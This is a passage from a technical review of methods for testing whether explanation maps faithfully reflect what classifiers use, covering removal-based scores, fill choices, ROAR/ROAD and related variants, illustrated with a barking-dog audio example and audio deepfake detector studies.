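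An evaluator can also alter the highlighted parts without removing them. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues, 2024) does this for a detector of manipulated faces. Earlier work had found that blanking out parts of a face could make such a detector more accurate. The paper instead adds faint noise to the three regions that a technique ranked highest, and adjusts it step by step until the detector classifies the image as real or the attempts run out. On one kind of forgery, the detector's accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.245 with the regions chosen by LIME, and to 0.571 with those chosen by Grad-CAM++, a gradient-based technique. LIME's regions caused the largest fall for three of the four kinds of forgery. The test shows where tailored noise can change the detector's output, which may not be where the detector originally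 found its evidence.

### Removing or keeping a fixed set

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models, uses two measures to evaluate the set R of input parts that an explanation selects. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score falls when R is removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how much the score falls when only R is kept, and lower is better.

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

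Sufficiency = f(x) − f(only R)

For the bark map's top four segments, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.34 = 0.56 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. A map can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the dog barked twice and a map highlighted only one bark, that bark would be enough for the answer, so sufficiency would be good. But removing it would change little, since the other bark remains, so comprehensiveness would be close to zero. The map is incomplete, but every segment it highlights is real evidence.

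*ERASER* repeats both measurements with five sizes of R, from the top 1% to the top 50%, and averages the results to avoid choosing a single size. Bolaños and colleagues later used the same percentages for sound. *ERASER* also reports a case in which the model's reaction distinguished LIME from random scores but human annotations did not. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, random scores matched the words that people had marked slightly better than LIME did (area under the precision-recall curve of 0.594 against 0.544). But removing the words LIME scored highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.223 on average, while removing random words lowered it by only 0.072.

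### Checking the size of the scores

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also test whether their sizes are right. Their measure, infidelity, is the average squared gap between the change in output that the map predicts and the change that occurs:

Infidelity = E_I [ ( IᵀΦ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

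Φ is the list of attributions, I is a change to the input that the evaluator draws at random, and E_I is the average over many such changes. If each change removes whole segments and each attribution is its segment's full contribution, IᵀΦ is the sum of the removed segments' attributions.

For the four removals above, the bark map predicts drops of 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. The actual drops are 0.35, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.56, so infidelity is 0.048. Most of the error comes from segment 15, which has an attribution of 0.20 although removing it increases the drop by only 0.05. A map that assigned 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.01 to the same segments would have an infidelity of zero and the same deletion curve.

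However, that map would fail on other removals. The poor order begins by removing segment 15, which lowers the model's output by 0.02 instead of 0.05. No fixed contribution for segment 15 fits both cases, because a segment's effect depends on which others are already missing.

An infidelity score depends on which changes to the input the evaluator samples. Yeh and colleagues proved that several familiar techniques are each optimal for a particular choice. If the evaluator changes one feature by a tiny amount, the best map is the gradient. If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the best map records the effect of each removal. If the evaluator removes random sets of features, drawn with suitable weights, the best map consists of the Shapley values. Infidelity can show that a map predicts the effects of one kind of change well, but the evaluator has to justify the choice of change.

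Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of the scores infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### Playing back what the map keeps

A simpler procedure multiplies the input by the map and runs the model once. For the bark clip, with the map scaled so that its peak is 1, segment 6 plays at full amplitude, segments 7 and 15 at half, segment 10 at a quarter and segments 8 and 9 at an eighth. The rest is silent. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) defines two scores for this procedure, in which Yᵢ is the model's confidence on the i-th of N intact inputs and Oᵢ its confidence after the multiplication:

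Average drop = 100/N × Σᵢ max(0, Yᵢ − Oᵢ) / Yᵢ

Average increase = 100/N × (number of inputs with Oᵢ > Yᵢ)

If the classifier's confidence in "dog" falls from 0.90 to 0.72, the drop for this clip is 20%. Confidence can also rise, for example when the map silences a distracting sound.

Input fidelity ignores confidence and checks only whether the predicted class stays the same:

Input fidelity = 1/N × (number of inputs whose predicted class does not change)

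*Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization* (2023) introduced it on the grounds that a model should not classify the explanation of one handwritten digit as another digit. *Focal Modulation Networks for Interpretable Sound Classification* (2024) applies it to sound and also uses a separate score for how much the highlighted part matters to the decision.

A second score is necessary because these measures reward maps that keep too much. A map that is 1 everywhere leaves the input unchanged, so its average drop is 0% and its input fidelity is perfect. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) shows this with a sham technique called Fake-CAM. On one network, its average drop was 0.15%, against 26.13% for the best of five real techniques, and its average increase was 45.51%, against 24.75%.

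The table summarises what each score measures and gives its value for the bark map.

| Score | What the evaluator does | What a good result means | Bark map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, deletion | removes parts from the top of the ranking down | the model depends most on the top-ranked parts | 0.39, 0.51 |
| Insertion | restores parts in the same order | a few top-ranked parts are enough for the answer | 0.59 |
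| Comprehensiveness | removes a fixed set | the model does much worse without the set | 0.56 |
| Sufficiency | keeps only that set | the set is enough by itself | 0.06 |
| Infidelity | makes many random changes | the sizes of the scores predict the effects | 0.048 |
| Average drop | multiplies the input by the map | the weighted input keeps the model's confidence | 20% |
| Input fidelity | multiplies the input by the map | the weighted input keeps the predicted class | class unchanged |

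### Four explanations of one deepfake detector

Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, applied most of these scores to a detector of synthetic speech that combines AASIST with Wav2Vec2, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of speech. They measured the detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where it rejects genuine speech as often as it accepts synthetic speech. The rate was 0.2% on ASVspoof 2019, which contains fairly clean recordings like those the detector had learned from. It was 10.8% on In-The-Wild, which has more realistic recordings and newer forgeries, and 6.6% on PartialSpoof, which mixes genuine and synthetic stretches within a recording.

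The team compared four techniques. Grad-CAM combines the responses of one network layer, weighted by their gradients. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP both approximate SHAP values. Here, DeepSHAP used 20 genuine recordings as its baseline, and GradientSHAP used silence. The transformer's attention weights set how much each moment of the recording draws on the others. The team's own method, GATR, follows these weights through all the layers and uses gradients to decide which ones matter. The maps explain each recording's true class, and the team replaced negative SHAP scores with zero.

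For one genuine recording, DeepSHAP assigned most of the importance to the pauses, while GradientSHAP assigned it to the speech. The techniques gave similarly conflicting results across the whole ASVspoof set.

To choose between the techniques, the team ran two removal tests. The first replaced the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of each recording with noise and measured the detector's error rate, which should rise quickly if the map is good. The second replaced the lowest-scoring parts, which should raise the error rate only slightly. Both tests used noise as loud as the recording because the detector's training included added noise, so silence would have been a more unusual input. The team also multiplied each recording by its map and computed average drop, average increase, input fidelity and average gain, which measures the size of increases in confidence. Each cell of the table gives the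 result on ASVspoof, then on In-The-Wild. The first two rows give areas under the error-rate curve.

| Score | Grad-CAM | DeepSHAP | GradientSHAP | GATR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on highest-scoring parts (higher is better) | 9.89 / 32.78 | 15.44 / 39.80 | 24.22 / 42.41 | 14.56 / 25.75 |
| Noise on lowest-scoring parts (lower is better) | 7.14 / 26.48 | 10.64 / 23.28 | 6.72 / 18.16 | 2.22 / 12.74 |
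| Average drop, % (lower is better) | 5.68 / 29.96 | 10.57 / 26.35 | 9.43 / 26.16 | 0.35 / 21.98 |
| Average increase, % (higher is better) | 67.54 / 60.33 | 58.89 / 58.96 | 63.21 / 60.67 | 75.29 / 65.44 |
| Average gain (higher is better) | 34.18 / 44.70 | 32.79 / 47.03 | 35.15 / 47.10 | 32.09 / 43.54 |
| Input fidelity (higher is better) | 0.945 / 0.736 | 0.882 / 0.541 | 0.959 / 0.669 | 0.998 / 0.938 |

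GATR was best on four of the six scores in both collections, and Grinberg and colleagues chose it by majority vote. But three of those four (average drop, average increase and input fidelity) are all computed from the recording multiplied by the map, so they are closer to one vote than to three. A map that kept most of the recording at nearly its original loudness would do well on all three. The comparison includes no random or uniform map to show how much of GATR's lead comes from this.

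The removal tests are more informative, but their results conflict. GATR was clearly best when noise replaced the lowest-scoring parts, so the parts it ranked high were enough for the detector. When noise replaced the highest-scoring parts, the damage was greatest with GradientSHAP's rankings in both collections, and least with GATR's of the four on In-The-Wild. Both results could be right if the evidence of synthesis occurs throughout a recording. The detector could then manage with only GATR's top-ranked parts or without them, like the classifier given a recording with two barks.

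### Partly synthetic speech as a coarse reference

PartialSpoof gave the team another check, because its labels mark which stretches are synthetic. For each technique they computed the relative contribution of a category c, such as synthetic stretches:

RCQ = 100 × (mean score in category c − mean score overall) / mean score overall

They then divided each technique's values by the largest magnitude among its categories to put all four on one scale. They also reported mass accuracy and rank accuracy, using the synthetic stretches as the mask.

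| Technique | Contribution, genuine stretches | Contribution, synthetic stretches | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.701 | 1.000 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| DeepSHAP | −0.702 | 1.000 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.701 | −1.000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| GATR | −0.703 | 1.000 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The contributions seem to show three techniques firmly on the synthetic speech and GradientSHAP firmly on the genuine speech, and Grinberg and colleagues read them that way. But dividing by the largest magnitude forces one value in each row to be 1 or −1, however small the original difference was. The other value carries no information about the maps either. The contributions, weighted by the time each category takes up, must cancel out:

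p × RCQ(synthetic) + (1 − p) × RCQ(genuine) = 0

Here p is the share of the time that is synthetic. The ratio of the genuine contribution to the synthetic one is therefore −p/(1 − p) for any map. A ratio of −0.70 means that p is about 0.41. The techniques in these two columns differ only in sign.

If about 41% of the speech is synthetic, a map with the same score everywhere would have a mass accuracy of about 0.41, which serves as a baseline. The four techniques range from 0.40 to 0.45. Before the division, the contribution of the synthetic stretches was therefore probably about +9% for DeepSHAP, +7% for GATR, +2% for Grad-CAM and −3% for GradientSHAP. These estimates are approximate because the published accuracies are rounded and averaging by recording would shift them slightly. GradientSHAP does favor genuine speech, but only very slightly. The only result clearly above the baseline is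 GATR's rank accuracy of 0.51.

Even a strong result would have been hard to interpret, because the detector may respond to the joins between genuine and synthetic speech. A faithful map would then peak at the edges of the synthetic stretches and put some weight on the genuine speech next to them.

The team also used GATR's maps to test claims from earlier work based on small numbers of recordings. In one such study, researchers listened to 100 samples per type of forgery and concluded that the telltale faults may lie in the vowels. On ASVspoof, GATR gave the highest importance to unstressed vowels in synthetic speech and the next highest, among speech sounds, to consonants. On In-The-Wild, all vowels were about equally important and consonants were the least important. For genuine recordings, pauses were the most important in both collections. These comparisons use the same normalised contributions,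 so they give the order of the categories but not the size of the differences.

### Removing frequency bands from machine sounds

A map can also be compared with a separate measurement of what the model depends on. Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* for a model that detects faulty machines by sound. The model learns what normal operation sounds like and gives a high anomaly score to recordings that differ from it. The recordings came from 14 kinds of machine, including fans, gearboxes and toy trains.

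The team divided each spectrogram into five frequency bands, each 1,600 Hz wide. They set one band at a time to zero and recorded how far the anomaly score moved in either direction. For each attribution map, they then computed the average score in each band and compared the two rankings of the bands with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a band's two ranks and n is the number of bands. With five bands, swapping two adjacent ranks gives 0.9 and reversing the whole order gives −1. The average over all machines was 0.884 for occlusion, 0.536 for Grad-CAM, 0.530 for integrated gradients and 0.400 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Grad-CAM varied most from machine to machine, from 0.922 on a toy car to −0.253 on a toy train.

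Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours occlusion. Occlusion maps and the reference both come from blanking out part of the input and recording the change in output. The high score shows that the effects of small removals predict the effects of large ones. This is useful to know, but it is weak evidence that occlusion describes the detector better than a gradient-based technique does.

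The test also lacks a loudness map as a control. Machines produce most of their energy at low frequencies, and zeroing a loud band changes the input more than zeroing a quiet one. A map that only marked the loudest bands might therefore correlate well with the reference without containing any information about the detector.

The paper is also unclear about which model supplies the reference. Its overview describes retraining the detector without each band, but its formula compares the outputs for intact and altered recordings. Retraining shows which bands a new model could do without, but the original may still have used them. When the team retrained without the highest band, average AUC rose from 73.5% to 76.8% on one set of machines but fell from 72% to 69% on the other.

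### Counting the size of the highlighted region

Insertion, sufficiency and input fidelity can all give good scores to a map that highlights far more than necessary. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, propose a score that subtracts the size of the highlighted region, called Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI). It uses a cut-off α on a map scaled from 0 to 1:

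Base score = ½ × [ Show(>α) − Show(≤α) + mean Show − mean Hide ]

MSI = base score − share of the input scoring at or above α

Show(>α) is the model's accuracy when only the highlighted parts remain, and Show(≤α) is its accuracy when only the other parts remain. Mean Show and mean Hide are the average heights of an insertion curve and a deletion curve, respectively, within the highlighted region.

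Singh and colleagues compare two maps of the same noisy picture of a digit, one highlighting 24.7% of the picture and the other 88.7%. Their insertion scores are 0.981 and 0.986, and both have a deletion score of 0.118. Their base scores are nearly equal, at 0.864 and 0.868, but MSI subtracts the highlighted fraction of the picture, which leaves 0.617 for the smaller region and −0.019 for the larger one.

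MSI also penalizes a map less than deletion does when the evidence is duplicated. If a map highlights one of two barks, Show(>α) and Show(≤α) are about equal and cancel out. But MSI's deletion curve starts after the evaluator has removed everything outside the highlighted region, so the other bark can no longer keep the score high, and the map can still get the second half of the base score.

The penalty is based on the assumption that small explanations are better. In the bark clip, each extra highlighted segment lowers the MSI by 0.05. For the speech detectors that respond to traces of compression, a correct map would highlight nearly everything, because those traces affect the whole file, and its MSI would be close to zero or negative. A low MSI can therefore mean that the map is too large or that the evidence is spread out.

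The weight of the penalty is also arbitrary, since nothing in the method justifies treating 10% of a picture as equal to 0.10 of the base score. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Grad-CAM had a slightly better base score than LAX, the team's own technique (0.374 against 0.345), and a better deletion score. LAX still scored higher on MSI (0.007 against −0.225) because it highlighted 34% of the picture, compared with 60% for Grad-CAM.

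LAX is a small network trained to produce maps that are as concentrated as possible while keeping the classifier accurate on the masked picture. This training goal is nearly the same as what MSI measures, so LAX's lead on MSI in all the experiments is weak evidence that the score is sound. The team recommends choosing the cut-off that gives the highest MSI for a given model and dataset, which can favour whichever technique the evaluator tunes it for. They tested the score only on images.

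### Comparing a map with its own reverse

A mean drop of 0.49 may be excellent for one clip and ordinary for another. The usual remedy is to subtract the score of a random map, but one random map is an unreliable sample and many are expensive. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, subtract the score of the same map with its ranking reversed. For a quality score q in which higher is better, the Quality Gap Estimate is:

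QGE = q(map) − q(reversed map)

To reverse the map, the evaluator gives the highest score to the part that had the lowest, the second-highest to the part that had the second-lowest, and so on. A map with the scores 0.1, −0.1, 9.0 and 4.0 becomes 4.0, 9.0, −0.1 and 0.1.

Suppose removing segments in the reverse of the bark map's order gives a mean drop of 0.015. The gap is 0.49 − 0.015 = 0.475, so the map's order matters a great deal. In a noisier clip, where removing any four segments ruins the answer, the same map might score 0.49 and its reverse 0.45. The gap would then be 0.04, and the map's ranking would be hardly better than average.

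The team checked how well QGE preserves the original score's ranking of different maps for the same input. On two small collections of tabular data, with nine and ten features, they tested every possible order, up to 3,628,800 for one input. On the larger collection, QGE kept 85% of pairs of maps in the same order. Subtracting the average of several random maps took more than six maps to match this, while QGE needs only one extra evaluation. On photographs, the team sampled 10,000 random maps for each input, and QGE again did better than a single random map for all five networks. It gave almost no gain for Faithfulness Correlation, a related score that varies widely between repeated runs.

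These results show that QGE puts a score in context with little extra compute. But the team used the original score's ranking as the standard, so the results don't show whether that score is right. If a deletion test gives high scores to the wrong maps, QGE will mostly do the same.

When a map has many equal scores, the gap depends partly on how the software breaks ties. The bark map has 14 segments at zero, for example, so its reverse has to put the highest score on an arbitrary one of them. Averaging over several tie-breaks would fix this but would offset some of the computation saved by using the reverse instead of random maps.

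## What removing part of a recording does to the model

A classifier can't process a recording with a hole in it, so an evaluator who removes part of a recording for a perturbation test has to put something in the gap. If white noise replaces a bark and the score for "dog" falls, the cause may be the missing bark or the added noise. Abrupt silence can also distort the score if the training data didn't include it. The main objection to perturbation tests is that such inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, so the classifier's response to them may be unreliable.

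The fill that replaces a removed part can range from a simple average value to inpainting (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024, *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*). The choice of fill can decide which attribution technique ranks first. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, compared techniques in six settings that covered images, sound and brain waves. They used three fills: zeros, values interpolated from neighbouring parts, and values from a copy of the input altered by an adversarial perturbation. No technique came first with all three fills in any of the six settings. On sound spectrograms, a different technique came first with each fill, and the techniques that came first with the other two fills were among the worst with the adversarial fill.

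### What classifiers hear in a fill

García-Peguinho and colleagues directly measured how fills affect sound classifiers. They took 1,100 AudioSet clips, 50 for each of 22 kinds of sound, including dogs, rain, gunshots and whispering. They tested three classifiers that each score 527 kinds of sound. These were AST, which is a transformer, and two versions of a convolutional network called PANNs. AST and only one version of PANNs were trained with SpecAugment, which blanks out random stretches of time and bands of frequency.

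The silence fill sets the spectrogram to zero. The average fill holds each frequency at its average strength over the clip, and the noise fill gives each frequency a random strength scaled to that average. The team first replaced whole clips with each fill. The table gives each classifier's most common top answer and its average confidence in that answer.

| Fill | AST | PANNs without SpecAugment | PANNs with SpecAugment |
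|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | silence (0.61) | silence (0.33) | music (0.19) |
| Average | mains hum (0.69) | buzzer (0.22) | sine wave (0.51) |
| Noise | white noise (0.47) | white noise (0.34) | static (0.23) |

García-Peguinho and colleagues conclude that no fill is neutral, but they count a fill as neutral only if the model's confidence is 0.5 for all 527 sounds. A classifier with no evidence should instead give each sound a confidence close to how often it occurs, which is low for most sounds. So a score of 0.19 for music may be little more than a default guess, because music is one of the most common AudioSet labels. The average and noise fills, however, clearly add evidence for particular sounds. AST ranked white noise highest for 969 of the 1,100 noise-filled clips.

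### On-axis and off-axis change

The team then made 9,600 partly filled versions of each clip for every fill and classifier, about 95 million in total. They divided the spectrogram into 25 blocks and kept each with probability one half. They redrew the block boundaries 300 times and made 32 versions each time.

The classifier's log-odds for the 527 sounds form a list v, which can be treated as a point in space. The study draws a line from the output for the fully filled clip to the output for the intact clip, and splits each partly filled clip's output into movement along that line (on-axis) and movement away from it (off-axis):

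d = v(intact) − v(filled)

Δv = v(partly filled) − v(filled)

τ = (Δv · d) / |d|²

Off-axis change = |Δv − τd|

The on-axis position τ is 0 for the fully filled clip and 1 for the intact one. If every part of the clip contributed a fixed amount, as LIME's weighted sum assumes, a version that kept half the clip would have a τ of about 0.5.

For example, suppose a classifier recognises only "dog" and "white noise". Its log-odds are (−3, 1) for a clip filled with noise, (3, −1) for the intact clip and (0, 2) for a half-filled one. Then d is (6, −2), Δv is (3, 1) and τ is 16/40, or 0.4. The output has moved 3.16, of which 2.53 is along the line and 1.90 is away from it, so 60% of the change is off-axis. LIME would use only the log-odds for "dog", which are halfway between −3 and 3, so it would not show that the half-filled clip scores higher for white noise than either the filled or the intact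 clip.

On average, 41% to 53% of the change was off-axis for AST and 67% to 77% for the two PANNs networks, depending on the fill. The on-axis and off-axis shares don't add up to 100% because each is the length of one component divided by the length of the whole change, and the two components are at right angles. In the example they are 80% and 60%. A change that is 41% off-axis is about 91% on-axis.

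The fill probably doesn't cause all of the off-axis change. If a clip contains a dog and music, cutting out the music lowers the score for "music" much more than the score for "dog", which moves the output off the line however neutral the fill is. The study has no control that separates this from the effect of the fill, so the figures of 41% to 77% are better read as an upper limit on the fill's effect. The best evidence that the fill has some effect is that the direction of the off-axis change was specific to each pairing of classifier and fill, and for most pairings it was similar whatever fraction of the clip remained.

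The log-odds for the correct sound also didn't rise in proportion to how much of the clip was kept. When AST received a clip with only 2.5% of the original and noise in the rest, they had already moved about halfway to their value for the intact clip. When more than three quarters of the clip was kept, they were higher than for the intact clip. A surrogate that adds a fixed amount for each part can't describe this.

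Off-axis change affects some attribution techniques more than others. For AST, it mostly shrank as more of the clip remained, which suits LIME because LIME gives extra weight to versions close to the original. For the PANNs networks, it peaked when about half the clip remained. KernelSHAP gives such versions little weight, while RISE, from Petsiuk and colleagues, weights all versions equally. García-Peguinho and colleagues did not compute attribution maps, so they have not shown how much these differences matter in practice.

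It may be possible to correct some of the off-axis change. With the silence fill, the change in the PANNs network trained without SpecAugment was concentrated in about eight of 526 possible dimensions, and a single direction accounted for 32% of its variance. But a developer would need a faithfulness score to check whether a correction improved the maps, and that score would depend on a fill.

### Fills that resemble the evidence

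A fill can also hide evidence. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where missing pressure waves can be a sign of disease. Replacing such a stretch with zeros barely changes it, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the stretch almost no credit. A removal test that fills with zeros would fail in the same way. The same problem probably affects tests of AASIST, a speech detector that Staněk and colleagues found to depend on silences, because replacing a pause with silence may leave the detector's evidence in place.

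Geiger and colleagues instead use a generative model to make a healthy version of the same recording as the baseline. On three medical datasets, this gave more faithful maps than zeros, blurring or random noise. The method needs a generator that can remove the evidence without changing anything else. That is feasible when the developer has many examples of healthy patients, but much harder when nobody knows which cues the detector uses.

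### Retraining on the altered data

If the model's unfamiliarity with the fill is the problem, one solution is to train a model on filled inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced this approach as ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. In every training and test image, they replaced an attribution technique's highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then trained a network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. A good technique should make the accuracy fall sharply, because the information the network needs is gone.

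A random control shows how much the fill can distort an ordinary removal test. A standard network correctly classified 76.68% of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. A network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

The team also built a small dataset with 16 features, of which only four were informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

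In the main experiment, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal on three photo collections. Only two variants of SmoothGrad did much better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

ROAR requires a lot of compute. The team trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. Like ordinary removal tests, it also works poorly when evidence is duplicated. If a dog barks twice in a recording, accuracy may not fall until both barks are removed.

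### Less revealing fills

Retraining creates another problem, because a new network can learn from where the gaps are. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR blanks out the side it is on, and the new network can get the answer from where the blank area is. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

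Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much class information the masks leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the masks alone, without the pixels' colours. With masks from one attribution technique, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

ROAD ("remove and debias") makes removed pixels harder to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little random noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, the software solves for all the missing values together.

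Rong and colleagues then compared removing the highest-ranked pixels first with removing the lowest-ranked first. The two orders should agree on which techniques are good. When the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour and the network was retrained, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01. With the new fill it was 0.61. The new fill also meant that the ranking of techniques hardly depended on retraining, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 between the retrained and original networks for the two orders. They therefore dropped retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one technique from 3,903 seconds to 33.

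Some disagreement between the two orders remained. Filling a gap based on its neighbours can also restore what the test was meant to remove. For example, if a hum runs through the whole recording, interpolating across a short gap brings it back.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that ROAR and ROAD share. Blurring an attribution map before the test adds no information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons for ROAR and 78 of 81 for ROAD. Song et al. suggest that both tests favour maps whose highlighted pixels form large connected areas. On a collection of bird photographs, removing a random 50% of the pixels and retraining left an accuracy of 71%, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left 28%, although neither choice depends on the classifier.

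Hsieh and colleagues' adversarial fill also needs no retraining. It changes the selected parts only slightly, so it leaves no conspicuous gap. They tested it with random maps, for which removing the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked parts first should make no difference. The difference was generally smaller with their fill than with zeros or interpolation. Their fill also gave the best agreement between the two removal orders in 30 of 48 settings, including 8 of 12 for sound. But like the tailored noise that Tsigos and colleagues added to faces, it may not show where the classifier found its evidence.

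### Fine-tuning on randomly masked inputs

The gaps in ROAR reveal the correct answer because they come from the attribution maps. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by fine-tuning the original model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, up to a fixed share of the input. It then tests attribution maps on this model by removing a random selection of the highlighted parts, never more than that same share, so the gaps look like those in the fine-tuning. The same fine-tuned model works for every attribution technique, whereas ROAR needs new models for each.

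To check the test, the team took a map from an established technique and made versions with increasing amounts of random noise, from 0% to 100%. More noise should make a map worse, so the correct order of the versions is known. The team then ranked the versions using four tests that remove highlighted parts. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the correct order, where 1 is a perfect match. R-Fidelity, an earlier method, also removes random selections but leaves the model unchanged.

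| Data and original map | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, integrated gradients | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

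F-Fidelity did at least as well as the others in every row and was the only test to get the order mostly right for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. But in the other three image rows, R-Fidelity did equally well without changing the model, so the random selection accounts for most of the improvement. Fine-tuning helped more on sensor readings from a boiler. When the test removed the parts the map ranked low, F-Fidelity scored 0.86 and R-Fidelity 0.53. For text, plain removal already scored perfectly. Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring how much a model's accuracy falls when random parts are missing, and fine-tuning only if it falls a lot.

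The known order depends on the original map being good, because noise can't make a useless map worse. The versions also differ by large steps, usually 20% noise at a time, while real techniques may differ by much less. The team did not test on sound.

### Negative scores that give away the answer

Cai and colleagues identify another reason why ROAR ranks well-founded techniques below random removal, which they call the sign issue. ROAR removes the parts with the highest scores first, so parts with negative scores stay in the input, and these can be highly informative.

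In one of their examples, the pixels with negative scores in a handwritten 7 form a 1. The stroke that the two digits share is evidence for "1", so it counts against "7". ROAR therefore leaves the stroke in pictures of 7s but removes it from pictures of 1s, where it has positive scores. After the removal, only the 7s have the stroke, and a retrained network can learn to identify them by it. Its accuracy stays high, so the map gets a poor score although it was correct. Cai and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such a shared feature becomes more informative about the label after the removal. A howl that dogs and wolves share could have the same effect in recordings.

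A part can even get a negative attribution when it supports the answer. Many classifiers turn raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across all classes. Suppose "dog" and "wolf" are the only classes and both have a raw score of 0, and a howl adds 0.5 to "dog" and 1.5 to "wolf". The probability of "dog" falls from 0.50 to 0.27, so the howl gets a negative attribution for "dog". This cannot happen in the AudioSet classifiers that García-Peguinho and colleagues tested, because those classifiers score each class separately.

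The sign issue explains part of Hooker's results. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two techniques that did well, have no negative scores. But when Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three ordinary techniques, those techniques performed only slightly better than random, so the large lead of the other two must have another cause. A plausible one is the preference for connected areas that Song and colleagues found, since SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both tended to remove whole objects.

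One remedy is to rank parts by the absolute value of their scores. This removes the shared stroke, but duplicated evidence, such as the two barks, remains a problem.

### Keeping the top features and fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues' preferred remedy is to keep the highest-ranked parts and remove the rest, so a good map should leave accuracy high. ROAR in effect requires a map to find everything informative about the label, whereas this test requires only that the parts the map ranks highest are useful to the model. A map that highlights one of two barks can pass this test.

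They propose three versions. Keep-and-retrain trains a new network from scratch. Keep-and-fine-tune continues training the original network on 20% of the data. KAFT-C, which needs the least computation, freezes all but the last layer of the network and trains that layer on 10% of the data. If it also makes a tenth as many passes through the data, training is a hundred times shorter than with keep-and-retrain. In the small experiments, KAFT-C used 10 passes instead of 30, 80 or 300, so training was about 30 to 300 times shorter.

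The table gives the percentage accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels. SmoothGrad is the ordinary version, which keeps the signs.

| Test | Random map | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ROAR (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| Digits, keep-and-retrain (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| Digits, KAFT-C (higher is better) | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
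| CIFAR-10, ROAR (lower is better) | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, keep-and-retrain (higher is better) | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-10, KAFT-C (higher is better) | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |

On the digits, integrated gradients ranks worst under ROAR and best under both other tests. The network still recognised 97% of the digits after ROAR removed the 90% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest, which shows how much information the negative pixels contain. On CIFAR-10, keep-and-retrain barely separates integrated gradients from SmoothGrad, while KAFT-C separates them more clearly.

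Cai and colleagues take these results as support for their tests because theory predicts that integrated gradients should come first. This support is weak because the tests fill the removed parts with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses. García-Peguinho and colleagues warn about this circularity. Cai's group argues that the baselines must match because an attribution only has meaning relative to its baseline.

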